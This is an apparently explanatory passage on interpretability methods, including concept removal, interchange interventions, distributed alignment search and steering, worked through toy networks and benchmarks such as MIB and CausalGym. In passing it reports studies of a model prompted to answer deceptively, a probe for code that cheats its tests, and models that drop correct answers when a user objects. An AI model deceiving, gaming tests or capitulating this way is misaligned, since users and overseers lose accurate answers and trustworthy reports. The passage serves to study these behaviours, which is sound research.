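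They compared six methods on subject–verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the target property was the number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was the number of the noun nearer the verb, "keys". They fitted the validation probes on data in which the two properties were independent, so that a probe for one couldn't succeed by detecting the other.

INLP and RLACE remove linear information. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but moves the state to the opposite value. The last three methods adjust the state, within a set limit, until a nonlinear probe predicts the opposite value. The table gives each method's scores at the final layer, at the strength that made it most reliable.

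| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Linear change of value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear change of value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Nonlinear change of value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear change of value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

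With every method, a stronger intervention was generally more complete, but past some point selectivity fell and reliability stopped improving. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two removal methods were the least reliable in nearly all layers.

Removal's low completeness scores may partly reflect how completeness is measured. INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, yet they score 0.33 and 1.00. Canby and colleagues point out that no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number, so the validation probes were never fitted on states with number removed. Their confident predictions on these states may be weak evidence of what the states contain. Leftover nonlinear information is unlikely to be the main explanation, since linear validation probes gave similar results.

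Canby and colleagues also found that more reliable methods changed BERT's answers more, which they take as support for the scores. But the comparison favours methods that change a property's value over methods that remove it. BERT began with 98.6 percent accuracy on a two-way choice, so perfect removal should reduce accuracy to about 50 percent, while a perfect change of value should reduce it to about zero. The selectivity scores are also limited because they cover only one other property.

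### Removing the features behind a truth probe

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers make finer removals by subtracting individual features from the state. Tiwari and colleagues did this at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, under a prompt that told the model to answer deceptively. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe's weights and by the output's sensitivity to each feature's activation, f. To remove a feature with direction d, they subtracted f·d from the state.

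The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, a small overlap but more than the 0.6 expected by chance. Removing shared features flipped more answers than removing probe-only ones, though part of that gap comes from how the researchers selected the features. The gap was smaller when they ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers, compared with 8.5 percent for probe-only ones.

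The next table helps to show how much the selection explains. Each set contains 16 features.

| How the features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both lists (shared) | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest alignment with the probe's weights | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Greatest influence on the output | 5.4% | 0.055 |
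| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing features chosen only by their estimated influence on the output flipped just 5.4 percent of answers, so that criterion alone can't explain the result for the shared features. The estimate is poor because it ignores the size of the feature's activation, f. Removing a feature changes the output by roughly f times the output's sensitivity to that feature, so removing an inactive feature has no effect, however high the sensitivity. Ranking features by this product would have been a stronger comparison.

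The first row is a less circular test because Tiwari and colleagues never used the model's answers in training. They trained a sparse mask to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, accounting for both alignment and activation. The resulting features still flipped 17.6 percent of the model's answers, nearly three times as many as the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe.

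This result supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title, *Decodability is Not Causality*. The features that contributed most to the probe's score also affected the answers most. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1 percent of answers, so the probe had found a direction that affected them. The probe's weights failed to identify the important features when used without considering how active each feature was.

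The success of the removal also depends on how well the autoencoder represents the state. In a second experiment, on a probe for code that cheats its tests, the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26 percent of the probe's score. Removing 50 features flipped 32.7 percent of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1 percent on the real state. Most of the information lay outside the features that the researchers could remove, so finding no change in the model's behaviour would have been weak evidence that the model does not use the information.

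### Checking that the output is still coherent

Removing information can make a model produce nonsense, which changes its behaviour but reveals nothing about the property. Tiwari and colleagues therefore checked whether the model still answered "True" or "False", and it always did. Removing the shared features took away only 5.7 percent of the state's length on average. Removing the features most aligned with the probe took away 13.9 percent but flipped fewer answers, so the size of the change doesn't explain why removing the shared features flipped more.

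Removing information can bias a model towards one answer even if all its answers remain valid. In a test on 800 statements, the model originally answered "True" to 710 and "False" to 90. Removing the shared features changed 86 of the "True" answers (12.1 percent) to "False" and 4 of the "False" answers (4.4 percent) to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign that the features have a causal role. That seems right, but a general bias towards "False" would produce the same pattern even if the features didn't represent truth. The toy network with c removed would also pass this coherence check, because it still gives a definite answer to every input.

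### Does a better probe predict a larger effect?

Probe accuracy doesn't establish that a network uses the information a probe finds, but a high enough score might make use more likely. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) suggest this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, a study of models that give up correct answers when a user objects. They asked the models trivia questions, challenged the answers, and recorded a flip whenever a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

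For each model, they computed the average difference in activations between cases where it changed its answer and cases where it kept its answer to the same question. They used this difference as a direction and scored it on questions left out of the fit. They decided in advance to count a direction as usable only if it reached an AUROC of at least 0.70 and beat a shuffled-label control. Three of the eight models had a usable direction, and all three had at least 7 billion parameters.

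They then projected the direction out of the residual stream at every layer in three models, two that had passed and one that had failed. The table gives the change in the flip rate on held-out questions.

| Model | AUROC | Change in flips, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

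Removing the direction from Qwen2.5-7B reduced flips from 17.8 to 13.0 percent without making the model more evasive. Removal had no detectable effect in the other two models, even though the direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had clearly outperformed its shuffled-label control. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a direction exceeds the 0.70 threshold predicts whether removing it has an effect.

Three models are too few to establish a link between AUROC and effect size. If the two were unrelated, the model with the highest AUROC would still have the largest effect a third of the time. Of the other two models, the one with the lower AUROC had the larger reduction (0.632 versus 0.710). The effects in the two Qwen models differ by 2.7 points, about one standard error, so the smaller model may well have a similar effect that the experiment failed to detect. The difference between Qwen2.5-7B and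 Llama is clearer, at about 2.5 standard errors, but those models also differ in architecture and training. Llama's text fell into repetitive loops in 13 percent of cases, both with and without the removal, which makes its result harder to generalise.

Aamir and Bin Adil also don't report an important control for the effect in Qwen2.5-7B, which is removing random directions from the same model. They use the null result in Qwen2.5-1.5B to argue that the intervention doesn't simply disturb behaviour, but a result from a different model can't rule that out. It's also uncertain what the direction represents. Each question appeared only once with each kind of objection, such as an emotional appeal or a claim of authority, so every flip also differed from its matched case in the kind of objection. However, directions fitted within each kind were broadly similar, with cosine similarities between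 0.10 and 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the main direction doesn't only detect the kind of objection.

A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, could test the proposed pattern. It passed with an AUROC of 0.720, but Aamir and Bin Adil postponed its removal experiment because of cost. They predict that removal will have no effect.

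## Testing use by swapping or adding information

Removing a property can leave the network in a state that no input would produce, such as one for an English subject with no grammatical number. It also lets researchers predict only that performance should get worse. A swap gives the property a different value, so researchers can predict which answer the network should give.

### Predicting the answer after a swap

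An interchange intervention tests a causal model of the task. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with two-digit addition. Its causal model adds the ones digits, sets a carry variable to 1 if the sum needs a second digit and 0 otherwise, and adds the carry to the tens digits.

To test whether a network has such a variable, we can use 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source:

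1. Work out the carry for both. In the base, 7 + 5 = 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the source, 0 + 7 = 7, so the carry is 0.
2. Give the base the source's carry and keep everything else. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2, so the causal model predicts 32.
3. Run the network on both prompts. Replace the part of the base state that supposedly holds the carry with the same part of the source state.
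4. Run the remaining layers and check whether the network answers 32.

The prediction is informative because neither prompt normally gives 32. The network would output 42 if the swap did nothing, and 77 if the swap copied the whole answer from the source.

As with PLOT, the score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Mueller and colleagues use only pairs on which the network answers correctly before the swap, so that its ordinary mistakes don't lower the score.

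### Scoring two kinds of pairs

Suppose the source is 18 + 34 instead. Its carry is also 1, so the causal model predicts that the answer will stay at 42, and even a swap that has no effect passes this test.

The pairs on which the causal model predicts a change form the sensitivity set, and the rest form the invariance set. A swap that does nothing scores 0 percent on the first and 100 percent on the second, so its overall IIA equals the percentage of pairs in the invariance set. A swap that copies too much information can do well on the sensitivity set but fail on the invariance set.

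The mix of sources varies between tasks in MIB. For addition, half of the sources are random, and about half of those change the carry. The other half of the sources should always change the answer. The MIB paper also describes these as leaving the carry unchanged, but its example, 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, changes it. An intervention that does nothing should therefore score about 25 percent. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) swapped random subspaces on this task and scored 26 percent.

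Another MIB task concerns a city's country, continent and language. Swapping the continent should change the answer to a question about the continent, but not to one about the language. Half of the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute, so an intervention that changes nothing should score about 50 percent. An IIA of 55 percent would therefore be almost no evidence here, though it would be good evidence on the addition task. Reporting IIA separately for the two kinds of question avoids this problem.

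In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and looked inside it for the logical relation between the objects of the two sentences. Probes could decode this relation at nearly every site tested. But on the sensitivity pairs, which the paper calls "impactful", swaps changed BERT's judgement as expected at only a few sites.

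At the best site, in layer 4, the largest group of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer had 383 of the 1,000 examples. For a recurrent network that had learned the task poorly, the largest such group had 7. But a group counted if it had just one pair whose swap changed the answer, so many of the successful swaps among the 383 may have been ones that should change nothing.

### Swapping along one direction

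To swap a single direction with unit vector v, we replace the base state's component along v with the source's:

h′ = h_base + [v·(h_source − h_base)]v.

In the toy network, suppose the base has c = −1 and the source has c = +1, with u = +1 in both. Their states are (−0.5, −2) and (1.5, 2). Changing c in the input would raise the output by 2, from −0.5 to 1.5. The next table gives the change in output for this pair and the IIA over all 16 combinations of base and source. The causal model's answer is the sign of c.

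| Direction | Where it comes from | Change in output | Sensitivity pairs | Invariance pairs | Overall IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Separating normal | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| (1, 4) | Logistic regression | 1.06 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| (1, 2) | Difference in means | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0) | What the network reads | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four directions classify c perfectly when used as probes, but only the last two always flip the answer. The invariance pairs don't distinguish between any of them.

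More than one direction can have a perfect IIA, because IIA compares only the final answers. If the source has u = −1, its state is (0.5, 2). Changing c alone should still raise the base's output to 1.5. Swapping along (1, 2) gives 1.3, and swapping along (1, 0) gives 0.5 because it copies u as well. No swap along a single direction gives the right number for every pair, since c and u move the state in directions that aren't perpendicular. An edit can get every pair right by reading c along (0, 1) and writing the change along (1, 2). This combines the filter and the pattern, much as LEACE does when it erases a property.

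### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions to swap. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced it because a variable need not occupy its own set of neurons. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a causal model, a site and a number of dimensions, k. Start with a random rotation matrix R.
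2. Rotate the base and source states to get Rh_base and Rh_source.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
5. Compute the cross-entropy between the network's output and the answer that the causal model gives after the same swap.
6. Adjust R by gradient descent to lower this loss, keeping the network and the causal model fixed, and repeat with other pairs.

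A small network from the paper shows why the rotation matters. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the neurons sum to more than 1.8. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), replacing the base's first input with the source's should change the answer to "true". The base neurons are (−0.34, 0.94) and the source neurons are (0.60, 1.28). Swapping the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network still answers "false". If we first undo the rotation, the coordinates are the inputs. Swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives neurons that sum to 1.88, so the network answers "true".

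Geiger and colleagues also trained small networks to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They used DAS to look for two variables, each representing whether the objects in one pair are equal. DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. A search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the groups that most closely matched the DAS subspaces reached 0.73. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training data.

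In another experiment, BERT classified pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Using DAS, the researchers found a subspace of layer 9 for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. They then trained a second rotation inside that subspace to find the identity of the first word, and reached an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. The swap had apparently transferred the identities of the two words rather than a judgement about them. A perfect IIA therefore doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable at that site, because later layers may compute it from information stored there. In the equality networks, by contrast, the subspace for whether the first pair is equal did not yield the identity of its first object, with an IIA of about 0.5.

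### Comparing probes, averages and DAS

The comparison with ridge regression on Llama-2-7B covered only one task. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of choosing a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, the original text is "the author near the senators" and the source text is "the authors near the senators", so swapping in information from the source should change the model's preferred verb from "is" to "are".

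They fitted each direction on 400 pairs, swapped along it on 100 others, and measured the change in the log odds of the source's word against the base's. They took the best token position in each layer and averaged over layers. The table gives the results for their largest model, Pythia-6.9B.

| Method | Effect of the swap | Margin over control task |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
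| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Clustering into two groups | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The probe's effect corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 31, and DAS's effect to multiplying them by about 21,000. But DAS is the only method that trains on the model's output. The control task replaces the correct words with "dog" and "give", which are unrelated to the grammar, and DAS could often make the model produce these too. After subtracting the effect on the control task, DAS had a smaller effect than both the probe and the difference in means.

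A larger effect isn't always more accurate. In the toy network, swapping along (0.85, 0.53) raises the output by 3.24, although changing the input raises it by only 2. This overshoot would raise the log odds score, which is one way DAS scores can be inflated. CausalGym also has no invariance pairs, since the base and source always differ in the property.

Linear discriminant analysis did little better than a random direction. With two classes, it gives the same direction as least squares, which fits Emneby and colleagues' finding that least squares favours directions with little variance. The probe beat the difference in means in all nine models, unlike logistic regression in the toy network. For models above 70 million parameters, Arora and colleagues report the better of two probe settings, which may explain some of the gap.

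### Sparse autoencoders on MIB

MIB tests sparse autoencoders but not probes or differences in means, so the two benchmarks can't rank all the methods together. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to choose which neurons, principal components or autoencoder features to swap. The table gives IIA in percent on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. In the two position tasks, the model chooses among four labelled answers, and the variable is the position of the correct answer.

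| Variable | Whole state | Autoencoder features | Neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, object colours | 46 (68) | 58 (65) | 66 (73) | 77 (91) |
| Position, science questions | 47 (72) | 55 (67) | 69 (82) | 74 (84) |
| Carry | 35 (45) | 38 (55) | 47 (58) | 54 (65) |
| City's continent | 53 (62) | 64 (72) | 68 (80) | 75 (83) |
| City's country | 47 (53) | 50 (57) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |

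DAS scored highest on all five variables. Autoencoder features did worse than individual neurons, even though researchers train autoencoders to find more meaningful units. These tests cover only those variables researchers specified in advance, so they don't show whether autoencoders help find unexpected variables.

The scores for the city's country are less impressive than they look, because leaving the model's state unchanged should already score about 50 percent. The evidence for a carry variable is also weak. In Gemma-2-2B, DAS reached only 35 percent at its best layer, the same as swapping the whole state, and Mueller and colleagues describe that model's results as at chance. They suggest that the models may not have a carry variable, or may represent it nonlinearly.

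A shared task in 2025 invited other researchers to improve on these scores. One team entered this part, with two nonlinear extensions of DAS (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). On Llama, the simpler extension raised the average for continent from 75 to 84 percent and for country from 58 to 70, but it scored 53 percent for the carry, against 54 for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method might construct a variable that the model doesn't have. The simpler extension did about as well as the more flexible one, so the gains don't seem to need the extra flexibility, but the simpler extension might still construct such a variable.

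### Training on the model's own answers

DAS needs someone to write a causal model that gives the right answer after every swap. Muratore and Mathis replace the causal model with a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should move the network's answer between them. They take the target probabilities from the network's own output on the source prompt. If the network gives the second option a probability of 0.8 on the source prompt, it should give the second option in the base prompt a probability of 0.8 after the swap.

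With the same data and training time, this method did about as well as DAS on MIB. It did worse on the questions about cities, where the model's own probabilities were more spread out.

A swap should transfer what the model computed, so using the model's own answers as the training target matters most when the model is wrong. On the science questions, Muratore and Mathis compared subspaces trained on Gemma-2-2B's probabilities with subspaces trained on the correct answers. In 111 test pairs, the model had answered the source question wrongly. After the swap, it gave the answer corresponding to this wrong one in 85.9 percent of cases with subspaces trained on its probabilities and 72.1 percent with subspaces trained on the correct answers.

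They also tested whether the subspaces still worked when the answer labels changed. After training on the original letters, they changed the labels to digits in one prompt at a time:

- With digits in the source only, the model chose the source's position on 92 to 96 percent of pairs.
- With digits in the base only, it did so on 45 to 49 percent, although it answered 95 percent of digit-labelled questions correctly.

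The model seems to store the position in much the same way for both kinds of label, but doesn't rely on this subspace alone when the question uses digits. The same was true of DAS subspaces. A high IIA on one format therefore doesn't show that the model always uses the same subspace.

### Adding a direction

Steering needs no source input, because the researcher chooses how far to push the state. In the toy network, adding 2 × (1, 2) to (−0.5, −2) gives (1.5, 2), the same state that a swap produces. Adding 10 × (1, 2) gives (9.5, 18) and an output of 9.5, although no input produces an output above 1.5. In a nonlinear network, a state this far outside the normal range may cause behaviour that no input would cause.

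A swap limits this problem because the value it inserts comes from a real input. It can still create an unusual combination, such as (1.5, −2) when we swap only the first toy coordinate. Steering also usually applies the same push to every input, which can make a general preference for one answer look like control of a property, as in Jayabahu's experiments. Swapping in values from sources that differ in the property tests whether the output changes with the value.

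Muratore and Mathis limited the size of their steering edits to roughly the largest changes that swaps produce at the same site. They trained a rule that calculates an edit for each requested answer. On the colour questions, the edits produced the requested answer 94.8 percent of the time. When they applied the same kind of rule to subspaces from other methods, it succeeded 81.7 percent of the time with DAS, 83.9 percent with principal components and 34.2 percent with random directions. Principal components did slightly better than DAS here, although they did much worse at swaps on this task in MIB. Successful steering is therefore weaker evidence that a subspace carries a particular variable than a successful swap is.

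On addition problems, swapping the carry subspace in Gemma worked 50.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Steering in a subspace trained for both purposes worked 63.7 percent of the time. Evidently, an edit trained to change the answer can have some effect even where swaps provide no evidence that the model uses the variable.

### Medical errors that steering did not correct

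Some information is decodable but doesn't help researchers correct the model's behaviour. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer medical questions ten times each. If at least six answers to a question were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", and tried to separate these errors from errors on questions the model usually got wrong.

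The probe was only modestly successful. It was 71.6 percent accurate, but always guessing the more common type of error would be 66.7 percent accurate. Its balanced accuracy was 62.3 percent, and it caught about a third of the overthinking errors.

Liu then tried 29 forms of steering on 1,273 questions. These included steering along directions from contrasts and from probes, at single layers and across several. None noticeably improved accuracy. Nine more attempts on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 percentage points. The same procedure worked for steering refusals, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement.

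Erasing the overthinking information with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu concludes that the information overlaps with what the model needs to answer the questions. Pushing the state along the direction shared by all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, which also fits this explanation.

Another explanation is that the direction may represent the result of an error rather than its cause, so pushing against it earlier wouldn't necessarily prevent the error. Liu fitted the main probes and contrast directions to the state at the end of the complete response, after the model had answered. At the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, a probe scored only 54.4 percent, where chance is 50 percent.

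The experiment could also have missed a small benefit. Taking the most common of ten answers raised test accuracy by 7.4 points, which roughly indicates how many errors were correctable. If steering had corrected a tenth of those errors without causing new ones, accuracy would have risen by about 0.7 points, within the range of changes seen on Qwen.

Liu also describes a case where the information was much easier to decode. Basu and colleagues (2026) found that probes could detect hazards in clinical triage with an AUROC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to make the model act on this information.

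### What a null steering result shows

A null result shows only that adding these directions, at these sites and strengths, didn't detectably change this behaviour on the inputs tested. The model may still use the information. The direction may separate the classes without moving the state in a way the model uses, like (0, 1) in the toy network. The model may already have used the information before the edited site, or may have another copy of it. Adding the same vector to every input may also help on some and hurt on others, leaving the average unchanged.

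Researchers can narrow down the explanation by testing the same site in other ways:

- Copy the whole state from a run with the desired behaviour. If this has no effect either, changing the direction is unlikely to help, and the researchers should try an earlier site or several sites together.
- If the whole-state swap works, learn a smaller subspace with DAS and test it on new pairs. Success there would suggest that the original steering direction was wrong.
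- Increase the steering strength until the output starts to deteriorate. A null result at low strength may only mean that the push was too small.

For Liu's errors, a natural source would be a correct answer to the same question, since the model produced both. But the two responses differ in wording and length, so it's hard to decide which token positions to match.

### How far the evidence from small models reaches

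The models in CausalGym and MIB have between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. These tests require access to a model's internal states, so outsiders can't run them on closed frontier models without the developer's help.

Results already vary within this range. DAS beat the control task by more than the probe did in Pythia models with up to 70 million parameters, but by less in every larger model. For the carry, DAS reached 65 percent at its best layer in Llama and 35 percent in Gemma. Mueller and colleagues attribute this difference to how the models split up numbers. Llama treats a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma uses a token for each digit. In Liu's study, the directions for different types of error had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 in Llama but only 0.34 in Qwen, a model of about the same size.

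Researchers can apply the same procedure to a larger model, but they would have to fit the directions and run the controls again. We can't infer from the small models which direction a frontier model uses, or whether the method that worked best on them would still work best.

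## When an intervention gives the wrong answer

An intervention can change the output as predicted and still mislead researchers about how the network works. This is more likely when the intervention is trained, because training optimises it to change the output, even through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use.

### When part of a state does more than the whole

Suppose we change c from −1 to +1 in the toy network and keep u at +1. The base state is (−0.5, −2) and the source state is (1.5, 2), so copying the whole source state into the base run raises the output by 2. Copying only the part along (0.85, 0.53), a direction 31.7 degrees from the first axis, raises the output by 3.24.

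To see why, take a unit vector at angle φ to the first axis. The two states differ by (2, 4), and the output is the first coordinate, so a swap along this direction raises the output by

cos φ × (2 cos φ + 4 sin φ) = 1 + cos 2φ + 2 sin 2φ.

The last two terms add up to at most √(1² + 2²) = √5. They reach this maximum when tan 2φ = 2, which gives φ = 31.7 degrees and an effect of 1 + √5, or about 3.24.

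| Part copied | Change in state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Along (0.85, 0.53) | (3.24, 2) | +3.24 |
| The perpendicular remainder | (−1.24, 2) | −1.24 |
| The whole state | (2, 4) | +2 |

Swapping the part changes the output more than swapping the whole, because the part leaves out a remainder that moves the output back. The part doesn't isolate c any better. If the source differs from the base only in u, swapping along (0.85, 0.53) changes the output by 0.72, compared with 0.2 along the difference in means, (1, 2). This problem doesn't show up in IIA, because both directions give the right answer on all 16 pairs.

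Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove a general version of this result. Let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the state, and let Δ be the difference between the source and base states. To first order, which means treating the output as linear over the distance of the swap, copying the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. If we split Δ along perpendicular unit vectors d₁, d₂ and so on, then

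w·Δ = (w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + (w·d₂)(d₂·Δ) + …

Each term is the effect of swapping along one direction, so the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together move the output in the opposite direction.

If every pair shares the same output direction, swapping along one direction can have at most ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of swapping the whole state, where θ is the angle between w and the average change in the state. The direction halfway between w and the average change gives this maximum. In the toy network θ is 63.4 degrees, so the maximum is 1.62 times the whole-state effect. Swapping along w or along the average change gives exactly the whole-state effect, which is why (1, 0) and (1, 2) both raised the toy output by 2.

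In language models the angle tends to be wider. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it at the readout, the last layer's state at the last token position, on tasks with two possible answers. The median was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3.

### How much comes from the training objective

DAS usually trains its direction with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the source's answer rises. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared this with a squared-error loss, which penalises any difference from the effect of replacing the whole input. At the readout, patching the whole state produces exactly that effect.

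They trained both versions from the same starting directions in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With cross-entropy, the learned direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. With squared error, the median difference from the whole-state effect was 3 percent.

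The comparison shows that a single network state contains directions with very different effects, and that the loss determines which one the researcher reports, although a direction trained to hit a target should be expected to come close to it. A comparison of directions computed without training, in six of the smaller models, supports this. Across sites, the difference in means had 0.88 times the total effect of whole-state patching, the average gradient had 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times.

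One objection is that whole-state patching copies other properties along with the target, and these might push the output the other way, making the reference too low. For example, CausalGym's agreement tasks change the subject's noun as well as its number. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs so that only the number changed, DAS still exceeded whole-state patching in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as before.

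A site inside the network usually produces only part of the full effect, so a loss that targets the full effect still inflates the result there. When a squared error instead targeted the effect of intervening on the site's whole state, the learned effect came close to that target.

These findings change how to read CausalGym's ranking of methods. On the median task, DAS scored 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that CausalGym's released code passed the base and source token positions in the wrong order, which affects 19 of its 29 tasks. After they corrected this, probes and differences in means scored almost as high as whole-state patching on those tasks, so the published scores understate these two methods. DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all 19 tasks, at each of the five model sizes they re-ran.

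A published sentiment direction gives weaker evidence. Tigges and colleagues (2024) reported that it scored 109.8 percent in Pythia-1.4B, on a scale where whole-state patching scores 100. When Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the code from three starting points, the mean was 114.7 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 85.0 to 137.4, so the original excess over 100 could be chance. The code also trained the direction at one word but tested it at every position in the layer, so training didn't directly optimize the reported effect.

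### A check to report beside a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. Use the site alone, or the effect it adds when swapped together with one other region of the sentence at the same layer, whichever is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
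3. If the learned effect is clearly above zero but the reference is not, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

In every case they also repeat the learned swap with attention frozen, so later layers keep their attention weights from the base input. This tests whether the swap works by making other positions attend more to the edited one.

The next table shows the results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B. The first three rows use a film review that calls the film "sweet" and says the writer "cherished" it, paired with a negative version of the review. The last row uses a sentence about a doctor that ends "I felt very". Each effect is given as a multiple of the change from replacing the whole input.

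| Site | Learned effect | Whole-state effect | Learned effect, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | About 0 | 0.43 |

The learned and reference effects agree at "sweet". At "cherished", the learned effect is 8.5 times the reference, and freezing attention removes nearly all of the excess. No attention layer follows the readout, so attention can't explain the excess there. At "very", the learned direction changes the output even though the network passes almost nothing through that site. Most effects like this were much smaller, with a median of 0.04 across 4,300 sites in six models.

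Whole-state patching is a suitable reference only if the swap should produce the source's own answer. In the addition example, copying the whole state from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 gives 77, but swapping only the carry should give 32. DAS can beat whole-state patching on such pairs without its score being inflated, because it leaves the other digits unchanged.

The reference would also miss an effect that needs three regions together, because it swaps one token position in each region and adds at most one other region. A mixture of base and source states can also exaggerate an effect, even without training. In Pythia-410M, copying the whole states at two words changed the output by about 20 percent more than replacing the entire input did.

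### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already warned that swapping a subspace can activate a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their example is a network with three hidden units. An input x produces the state (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second, so it equals x. The first unit doesn't affect the output, so they call it causally disconnected. The second unit is dormant, because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

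Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| What we copy from the source | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The part along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The direction (1, 1, 0) combines the disconnected and dormant units. The first unit differs between the two inputs, and the swap writes part of that difference into the second unit, where it changes the output. Judged by the output alone, this swap is as good as copying the third unit, which normally carries the signal. It also passes the ratio check, because it has the same effect as swapping the whole state.

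Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences that named two people and stopped just before naming the one who was being given something. If Mary and John are out shopping and John hands over some milk, the right answer is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for name order in layer 8's MLP block, which earlier work suggested the model hardly used for this task. They then measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100 percent means that the preference disappears.

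Swapping the whole MLP activation scored −8 percent, meaning it slightly strengthened the preference, while swapping only the learned direction scored 46.7 percent. They then removed the part of this direction that the block's output weights ignore. If the block normally carried the signal, the remaining part should have worked about as well, but it scored only 13.5 percent. On the same test, the score for a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent. They regard that direction as faithful to the model's computation, although it, like the MLP direction, scored higher than swapping the whole state, which scored 123.6 percent.

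Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that the third unit in the small network would also fail the test, even though it plainly carries the signal. Removing the part that the output ignores turns (0, 0, 1) into (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the new vector gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the effect seems to collapse.

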